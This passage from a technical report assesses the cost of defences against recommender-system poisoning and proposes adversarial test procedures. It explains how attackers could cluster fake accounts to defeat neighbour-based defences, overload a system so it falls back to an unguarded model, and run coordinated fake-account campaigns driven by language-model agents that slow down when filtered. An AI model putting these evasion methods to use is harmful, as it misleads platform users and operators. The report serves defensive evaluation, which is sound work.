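Running RVD in the background on 1 per cent of requests could still help find the attack. The operator would compare its lists with the base model's and look for items that RVD keeps dropping. At 1,000 requests a second, this would take less than one extra worker for matrix factorisation and produce 864,000 comparisons a day. RVD would drop legitimate niche items too, so someone would have to check who had rated each item. If the check found fake accounts, the operator would have the list of accounts needed for deletion or unlearning. No published experiment has used RVD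 in this way.

### Fine-tuning on the user's device

Xu and colleagues also suggest that, for small models, the server could send the model and the neighbours' ratings to the user's device and let it do the fine-tuning. This moves the computation off the operator's servers but creates a privacy problem. On ML-1M, each device would receive about 2,000 ratings from 11 or 12 other people. Removing the names would not fully protect these people, because anyone who knew a few films a neighbour had rated might recognise that person's list and learn the rest.

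Attackers could collect the same data by opening accounts and asking for recommendations. They would also receive the model's parameters, which most real attackers have to guess.

### The cost of cleaning histories and screening items

RETURN needs no training at serving time, but by default it runs the recommender on ten cleaned versions of the user's history. Ning and colleagues timed RETURN and competing methods on LastFM.

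| Defence | Seconds per recommendation |
|---|---|
| Safety instruction | 0.30 |
| Random deletion | 0.30 |
| Random deletion with a vote over ten versions | 0.72 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.73 |
| RETURN | 0.86 |
| Paraphrasing | 1.23 |

The comparison between the two kinds of random deletion suggests that processing ten versions takes a little over twice as long as processing one, perhaps because the hardware handles several together, though the amount of computation may still be close to ten times as large. RETURN presumably spends its remaining 0.14 seconds looking up which items occur together and choosing replacements.

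On average, the default settings produce only about three different versions out of ten, so skipping the duplicates would save about 70 per cent of the model calls. Ning and colleagues found that varying the number of versions had little effect on RETURN's performance, although RETURN did clearly worse on ML-1M without a vote.

Repeated calls add more delay and expense with a large hosted model. In *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026), one call to GPT-6-Sol typically took between 1.3 and 1.6 seconds to rank 20 candidates, and between 6.4 and 9.0 seconds for the longest lists tested. Ten calls in a row for 20 candidates would take at least 13 seconds. Running them in parallel would avoid the extra wait, but the operator would still pay for all ten.

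Screening takes far less computation per request if the operator checks an item's text only when it changes. If sellers make 10,000 edits a day and each check takes two seconds, a single worker could finish the day's checks in under six hours. Checking a million existing items would take that worker 23 days, but the operator only has to do it once for each version of the detector.

### Faster methods designed for changing tastes

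Some newer methods adapt a recommender during serving with far fewer computing resources than RVD. They were designed to keep up with changing tastes or data and were not tested against attacks, so their results show what resources adaptation can require but not whether it would stop manipulation.

ReAd, the method in *Retrieve-then-Adapt* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adapts to each user without changing the model's parameters. It stores numerical summaries of user histories, each with the item that came next. When a user arrives, it retrieves the next items from the most similar histories, combines them and mixes the result with the model's own prediction. A small extra module, trained beforehand, sets the weight of each retrieved item.

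On ML-1M, the base model DuoRec took 1.06 milliseconds per batch. Adding ReAd raised that to 4.76 milliseconds, or about 0.02 milliseconds per user at the paper's batch size of 256. The hit rate at 10 rose slightly, from 0.2859 to 0.2897. A larger service would have to search many more histories, and Tang and colleagues suggest using approximate search for this.

ReAd would be a weak defence against poisoning. Its stored histories come from the training data, which may include fake users. Its mixing formula also gives the original model between 27 and 73 per cent of the weight, depending on how confident the two predictions are. If a poisoned model gives a promoted item a probability of 0.2, the final probability is at least 0.054 even when no retrieved history supports the item. That could be enough to rank it near the top of thousands of items.

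Like RVD, test-time training changes the model's parameters, but it can share the work among users. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose T2ARec in *Test-Time Alignment for Tracking User Interest Shifts in Sequential Recommendation*. It takes one training step on a batch of 4,096 users, makes all their recommendations and then restores the parameters. The step uses two training objectives that need no correct answers. One compares the model's internal measure of time with the real gaps between a user's interactions. The other moves the model's summary of the user's interests one step forward and back, and checks that it returns to where it started.

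The table compares the speed of T2ARec and Mamba4Rec, a similar model without test-time training. The last two columns show T2ARec's hit rate at 10 with test-time training switched off and on.

| Data set | Batches per second, Mamba4Rec | Batches per second, T2ARec | Hit rate, step off | Hit rate, step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | 2.82 | 1.02 | 0.2899 | 0.2932 |
| Amazon groceries | 3.11 | 2.05 | 0.1033 | 0.1102 |
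| Zhihu | 3.01 | 1.36 | 0.0389 | 0.0402 |

Even at the lowest of these speeds, T2ARec serves almost 4,200 users a second, whereas a worker running RVD with matrix factorisation on Yelp serves 18. The models, data and possibly hardware differ, but sharing one training step among thousands of users clearly saves a lot of computation. On ML-1M, however, adaptation raises the hit rate by only about 1 per cent in relative terms and cuts speed by well over half.

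This approach won't work for RVD without changes. If 4,096 random Yelp users each contributed 100 neighbours, the combined group would include nearly every account, and RVD would be training on the poisoned data again. The operator would have to batch users with similar tastes, who could share a small set of neighbours. T2ARec itself doesn't suit a recommender that is already running, because Zhang and colleagues build the two exercises into the original training. Neither exercise trains the model to lower a promoted item's score.

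Another option is to change the data the model reads. *Test-Time Adaptation on Recommender System with Data-Centric Graph Transformation* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning during serving uses too many resources and causes too much delay for real-time recommendations. Its method, TTA-GREC, works with models that read a graph linking users to items. It uses the trained model to predict which items each user is most likely to choose, adds these as links, and keeps mainly the links the model weights most heavily. It also revises a second graph of facts about the items.

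It is unclear how much time this saves. The paper's table lists the same running time for training and testing in every row, such as 488.17 seconds for both on Last-FM, so readers can't use it to work out the time per request. The method could also make poisoning worse. If fake users' data has led the model to favour a promoted item, the model will predict that item for many people, and TTA-GREC will then treat those predictions as evidence of real interest.

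### New users, past recommendations and rollback

RVD does little for new users. A user with no history has no meaningful embedding, so they have no meaningful neighbours. After a few ratings, the training penalty keeps their embedding close to zero, so the nearest accounts will often be other users with few ratings, who provide little to train on. The operator needs a separate list of recommendations for newcomers, and it shouldn't come from the poisoned base model. Editors could choose the list, for example, or the operator could build it using only ratings from long-standing customers.

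RVD also makes it harder to explain or reproduce an old recommendation, for instance when a seller complains that an item has disappeared. The operator would need the version of the base model, the user's data, the list of neighbours, their ratings at the time and any random choices made during fine-tuning. At 1,000 requests a second, storing the identities of 100 neighbours per request would add about 35 gigabytes of records a day. If some neighbours have since deleted their accounts, the operator may no longer be allowed to keep their ratings. Saving the final list together with the base model's list is simpler and at least shows what RVD changed. With T2ARec, the result depends on everyone else in the batch, so fully reconstructing it would require the histories of 4,095 other people.

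To update an earlier version of *RecoGEM*, engineers rebuilt the serving program and sent it straight to machines handling requests, which made the slowest responses two to three times slower. They now prepare and check each new version separately, then redirect requests to it in one step. An operator of RVD should switch the model, user embeddings and stored neighbour lists together in the same way. Embeddings from two training runs don't share a coordinate system, so distances between old and new ones are meaningless.

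The system should keep the stored parameters read-only and fine-tune only a temporary copy. Otherwise, a crash between fine-tuning and restoring could leave one user's adapted model in place for the next user. Keeping the previous version of the model lets the operator revert quickly, but that version also needs the defence if it learned from the same fake accounts.

The operator also has to decide what happens when RVD exceeds its time limit. Falling back on the base model would return a manipulated list, and this would happen most often at peak hours. The user's last adapted list is a safer substitute. The share of requests that use any substitute is worth monitoring alongside response times, which could stay low even if the defence was hardly running.

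## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows about it

A defence that meets its time limit can still fail against an attacker who has studied it. If RVD stops the seven attacks in its published tests, an attacker who knows about RVD will use a different one. The defence that trains three models together, for example, stopped an existing attack but largely failed against one designed to evade it. Testing a defence only on older attacks therefore leaves out the most important test, which is against an attacker who knows about the defence.

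### Nine image defences that looked better than they were

Defences for image classifiers have already been tested this way. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that do extra computation on each image as it arrives. Seven clean the image before the model reads it, much as RETURN cleans a history. The other two adapt the model itself, as RVD does. The attacker knows both the model and the defence, and can change every pixel by a small amount.

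All nine defences did worse than their designers had reported. Four of them weakened a model that was already robust. The table shows accuracy on attacked images for these four.

| What the defence does | Accuracy reported | Accuracy on re-testing | Model without the defence | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that settles into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Pushes the image away from every class at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
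| Alters the image until a second network rates it as less suspicious | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Alters the image so that transformed copies of it match better | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |

Of the nine defences, one made no difference and four improved weak models. The best of these improvements was from 0 to 33.7 per cent, but the designers of that defence had reported 69.7 per cent. Inference took between 2 and 518 times as long with the defences as without them.

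Several of the original tests attacked the base model and then passed the altered images to the defended one. This was a weak test, and the attack software made it weaker by returning the original image whenever it failed to fool the base model, so many of the "attacked" images were clean. The first defence in the table had an accuracy of 60.9 per cent on images from that software and 52.2 per cent on images altered at full strength.

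In another case, the designers had argued that nobody could attack the defence directly because its calculations were too complicated to work backwards through. Croce and colleagues attacked it using a rough approximation of those calculations, and accuracy fell from 34.5 to 5.6 per cent. Random noise can also make a defence look strong, since an attack that works on one run may fail on the next. Testers can correct for this by averaging over many runs while designing the attack.

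### What carries over to recommenders

The lesson applies most directly to history cleaning and content screening, because the attacker chooses the model's input at the next request. Tests of RETURN used CheatAgent, which computes its insertions against the undefended recommender. This same shortcut misled the designers of the image defences.

Unlike someone who alters an image and can tailor the change to that image, an attacker who poisons a recommender has to commit to one set of fake accounts before training. Those accounts must then take effect through thousands of different neighbourhoods. To improve them against RVD, the attacker has to train a model, fine-tune it separately for many users and check which of those users are recommended the target item.

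That is slow but feasible. With matrix factorisation, one worker could produce the defended lists for all Yelp users for fifty rounds of improvement in a little over 11 hours, plus the time to retrain the model. Sampling 1,000 users would make this much faster.

RVD also seemed to strengthen a model trained with RMF, but the four image defences in the table had likewise appeared to improve robust models until researchers tested them with attacks that took the defences into account.

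### How many neighbours are fake

An attacker who knows about RVD doesn't need to compute anything complicated, because the defence depends on the simple assumption that few of a user's neighbours are fake.

Suppose 3 per cent of accounts are fake and spread evenly among the real ones. Each neighbour then has a probability of 0.97 of being genuine, so the probability that all 12 are genuine is 0.97¹², or about 0.69. The table gives the same calculation for other values of k that Xu and colleagues used.

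| Neighbours (k) | Expected fakes | Chance of no fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.36 | 69% |
| 70 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 100 | 3 | 5% |
| 900 | 27 | Almost 0 |

With k = 900, practically every user has fake neighbours, but this alone doesn't make the defence fail, because the share of fakes matters more than their number. When unrated items count as 0, long fine-tuning moves an item's score towards the neighbours' average rating. If 27 of the 900 neighbours rate an item 5 and the rest haven't rated it, that average is only 0.15.

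Suppose the last place on a user's list goes to a popular film that a third of the user's neighbours have rated 4. Its average is 1.33, counting missing ratings as zero. With k = 12, three fake neighbours who rate the promoted film 5 give it an average of 1.25, which is too low to displace the popular film, but four give it 1.67, which is enough. If the fakes are spread evenly, the chance that a user has four or more among 12 neighbours is about 0.03 per cent, or about two of the 6,040 users in ML-1M.

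### Fakes gathered around one audience

Suppose the attacker wants to reach 300 people with similar tastes and places all 180 fake accounts among them. Fakes are still 3 per cent of all accounts, but they make up 37.5 per cent of the 480 accounts in this part of the embedding space.

| | Fakes spread evenly | Fakes gathered around 300 users |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fakes among 12 neighbours, within the audience | 0.36 | 4.5 |
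| Chance that a member of the audience has no fake neighbour | 69% | 0.4% |
| Share of the audience with the item on their list | 0.03% | 72% |
| Share of all users with the item on their list | 0.03% | 3.6% |

The attack reaches about 215 of the 300 people the attacker cared about, so RVD has failed for nearly three quarters of them. Yet the target hit ratio over all users is only 0.036. That would look like a success for the defence, since about half of the reliable figures in the published RVD results were below 0.05.

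The calculation assumes that the fake accounts mix evenly with the audience and affect nobody else. An attacker would rarely place them so precisely, since retraining can move both the fakes and the real users. The audience also has to be small. If the same 180 fakes were spread among the 1,700 or so women in ML-1M, they would make up about 10 per cent of that group, and only about 2 per cent of the women would have four or more fake neighbours.

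A larger k would help against this particular attack by including people from outside the audience. In the example, the promoted film's average falls to 1.33 only when k reaches 675, more than a tenth of all accounts. Recommendations based on so many people would be much less personal.

### Recent attacks that a test should include

Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 would test a defence harder than older attacks do. The table shows one result for each. The last row covers only the users the attacker chose to target. The results use different list lengths and ways of counting, so the rows aren't comparable.

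| Attack | Fake accounts | Data and model | Exposure without an attack | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated agents (AGAS) | 0.5–3% | ML-100K, matrix factorisation, top 10 | 0.18% | 1.36% | 4.00% |
| Transferable poisoning (SharpAP) | 1% | ML-1M, BPR, top 20 | 2.94% | 3.44% | 4.48% |
| Diffusion-generated profiles (DLDA) | 1% | ML-1M, a graph model, top 50 | 0.04% | 0.39% | 0.83% |
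| Indirect promotion (IndirectAD) | 0.1% | Amazon books, matrix factorisation, top 20 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |

AGAS, the attack described in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to an attacker who adapts. One language model coordinates a group of fake accounts run by other language models. It checks the recommendations those accounts receive, then has each account promote the target, behave like an ordinary user or pause. It also slows the campaign down when the platform seems to be filtering it. Getting a target into the top ten took about 24 minutes.

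Nguyen and colleagues tested AGAS against five detectors of fake accounts. On ML-100K, the detectors' F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct, was between 0.33 and 0.35 for AGAS and between 0.71 and 0.93 for earlier attacks. However, the detectors' accuracy against AGAS was at most 0.40. The published figures are consistent only if about half of the tested accounts were fake, in which case random guessing would be right about half the time. A detector that does worse than guessing becomes useful if the operator reverses its verdicts, so these results are weak evidence that AGAS is hard to detect.

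*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* presents SharpAP, a method for attackers who do not know the real model. Older attacks tune the fake accounts to one substitute model. SharpAP first shifts the substitute's parameters in the direction that weakens the attack most, then improves the fake accounts against the shifted model. Adding SharpAP to an existing attack, RevAdv, raised exposure from 3.33 to 4.34 per cent on BPR, but only from 7.43 to 7.83 per cent on a model similar to the substitute.

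The same experiments included attacks on one audience, the 1,705 women in a version of ML-1M with 6,014 users. The researchers measured how much more often popular target items reached women than men. With BPR and lists of ten, this gap was 1.1 percentage points before the attack, 1.5 after RevAdv and 3.6 after RevAdv with SharpAP. The researchers then tried a detector and two kinds of robust training. The best of these reduced the gap to 2.3 points, removing about half of the attack's effect.

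In a plot of the embeddings, SharpAP's fake accounts were scattered among real users, while RevAdv's formed tight clusters. Testing RVD only against RevAdv might therefore make fake neighbours look rarer than they would be in practice.

DLDA, an attack from *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. It turns random noise into a fake profile step by step, guided by the target item and a real user who chose it. The gain over earlier attacks varied widely. On ML-1M, exposure more than doubled with the graph model in the table but rose only from 0.26 to 0.30 per cent with another model.

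Qiao and colleagues calculated how unusual DLDA's fake profiles looked on several statistical measures, but didn't try the attack against a working defence. They used ML-100K, where 1 per cent of users means nine fake accounts. On one measure, the fakes were on average closer to the centre of the user population than real users were (a distance of 1.13 against 1.63). Fakes near the centre could become neighbours of many ordinary users, which is another reason to include them in a test of RVD.

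*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs the fewest fake accounts. It promotes an item that the audience is likely to accept and uses the fake accounts to link that item to the real target. The Amazon experiment used only ten fake accounts. The published percentages are consistent with an audience of about 1,050 people, 12 of whom received the target.

These 12 people had similar tastes. When Mao and colleagues aimed the attack at a random third of users instead, exposure fell from 1.14 to 0.40 per cent. This supports the concern about gathered fakes, although the attack was not designed to exploit neighbours.

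Mao and colleagues tried two detectors. The first gave genuine users higher suspicion scores than fakes in most comparisons, so an operator would again have done better by reversing it. The second looked for unusual pairs of items. It ranked a fake account as more suspicious than a genuine one 72 per cent of the time when every fake account contained the linked pair, but only 61 per cent when 30 per cent of them did. Including the pair in fewer fake accounts also cut the target's exposure from 0.74 to 0.40 per cent.

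None of the four studies tested a defence that acts at inference time, so they don't show whether RVD would stop these attacks. Testing it would be hard because the effects are small. On ML-100K, the difference between AGAS and the best earlier attack is about 25 people.

### When the defence learns from the attacker

Adapting a model during serving can also give attackers a new way to manipulate it. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on four methods that update an image classifier as new images arrive and keep each update for the next image. The attacker could submit images but could not see the model's parameters or answers. Against one of the four methods, ten poisoned images cut accuracy on ordinary images from 76.2 to 41.8 per cent.

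The damage faded when enough ordinary images followed the poisoned ones. In a test on blurred images, accuracy was 66.2 per cent after 500 poisoned images followed by 500 ordinary ones, and 44.4 per cent when the order was reversed. Compressing the images or reducing their colours didn't stop the attack. Training the model on poisoned examples beforehand stopped it, but lowered general accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long.

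RVD restores the stored parameters after every request, so this kind of damage can't build up from one user to the next. A system that shares a training step among many users is more exposed. In T2ARec, 180 fake users in a batch of 4,096 could affect the recommendations for everyone else in the batch.

RVD has a similar weakness if it reads the neighbours' latest ratings. A fake account could behave normally until the model has been trained, then rate the target item. The rating would influence nearby users at their next request, without any retraining. An operator can prevent this by having RVD use only ratings from the last training run, but RVD would then ignore what honest neighbours have done since.

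### A test procedure

The operator should choose the limits in this table before seeing any results, since it is tempting to relax them afterwards.

| Step | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down what the attacker wants, knows and controls | The defence works only while a setting such as k stays secret |
| 2. Run the defence on data without fakes | Accuracy falls by more than the limit |
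| 3. Attack the undefended model | No attack raises the target's exposure by more than chance would |
| 4. Attack the defended model with the defence in mind | Exposure exceeds the limit, or robust training alone does as well |
| 5. Break the results down by user group | Exposure exceeds the limit in any group |
| 6. Measure the exposure of honest niche items | They lose more exposure than the limit allows |
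| 7. Measure delay under heavy load | The slowest 1 per cent of requests take too long, or late requests get the base model's list |
| 8. Repeat the test over several rounds of retraining | The target's exposure, or the harm to niche items, keeps growing |

The threat model in step 1 should give the number of fake accounts as well as their share of all users. On a service with a million users, 1 per cent is 10,000 accounts and 0.05 per cent is 500. The network that TikTok reported in Romania had about 27,000 accounts, which would be 2.7 per cent of such a service. Croce and colleagues let the attacker know everything except the random numbers that the defence draws, and a recommender test can do the same.

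Step 2 needs the base model and a robustly trained one, each with and without the defence. These four versions are the baseline for every later comparison. This step also shows whether the defence harms users with clean histories, as RETURN does.

The third step avoids crediting a defence with stopping an attack that had no effect. In the SharpAP experiments, the random attack hardly changed exposure on BPR, while results varied between runs by several tenths of a percentage point. A defence tested against that attack could appear to restore the original exposure without having any measurable effect. If even strong attacks have no clear effect, the test can't justify the defence, and the operator may not need one.

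In step 4, the right attack depends on the defence:

- For RVD, the tester gathers fakes around one audience and improves them using the defended system's recommendations.
- For history cleaning, the planted items should fit the rest of the history.
- For content screening, the tester rewrites the text until the detector accepts it. GuardAgent's success against an unseen attack is no substitute, because nobody had designed that attack to get past it.
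- For influence limits, the fake accounts first earn trust with helpful ratings.

The tester should also run the older attacks. If one of them does better than the new attack, the tester has designed the new one badly and should improve it before drawing conclusions. Croce and colleagues also recommend an attack that uses only the system's final answers, because a defence can hide the information that other attacks need without making the system safer. If the defence uses random numbers, the tester should average the results of repeated runs or use the same numbers in every run.

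For step 5, the operator can group users by age or gender if it has that information, by the number of items they have rated, and by similarity of taste. It should form the taste groups from the data without fakes, so that the attack can't change them. Small groups produce false alarms. If an item normally reaches 1 per cent of users, it reaches an average of three people in a group of 300. Among 20 such groups, there is about an even chance that the item will reach seven or more people in at least one group without any attack. Each group therefore needs its own baseline from repeated runs.

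Step 6 matters because RVD can't distinguish a group of honest fans from a group of fake accounts. A value of k large enough to exclude the promoted film in the earlier example would also hide an obscure film from the people most likely to enjoy it. The tester should measure how often niche items are recommended to their likely fans, because an average over all users would hide the loss.

An attacker can also interfere with the timing in step 7. With RVD and matrix factorisation on Yelp, 180 fake accounts that each refresh once a second would keep ten extra workers busy. If the system falls back on the base model when it runs late, an attacker who overloads it can switch off the defence for other users. The test should include a flood of refreshes like this at peak traffic.

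Step 8 lets the attacker learn over several rounds. In each round, the tester retrains the model, shows the fake accounts their new recommendations and lets the attacker change the accounts' behaviour within the same budget. AGAS used 18 rounds, and the target's exposure kept rising with more rounds. The simulation should also include clicks from real users, because these become training data for the next model. If a niche item loses a fifth of its exposure in every round, about a third is left after five rounds. A promoted item that gets past the defence gains clicks from real users, and those clicks stay in the data even if the operator later deletes every fake account.
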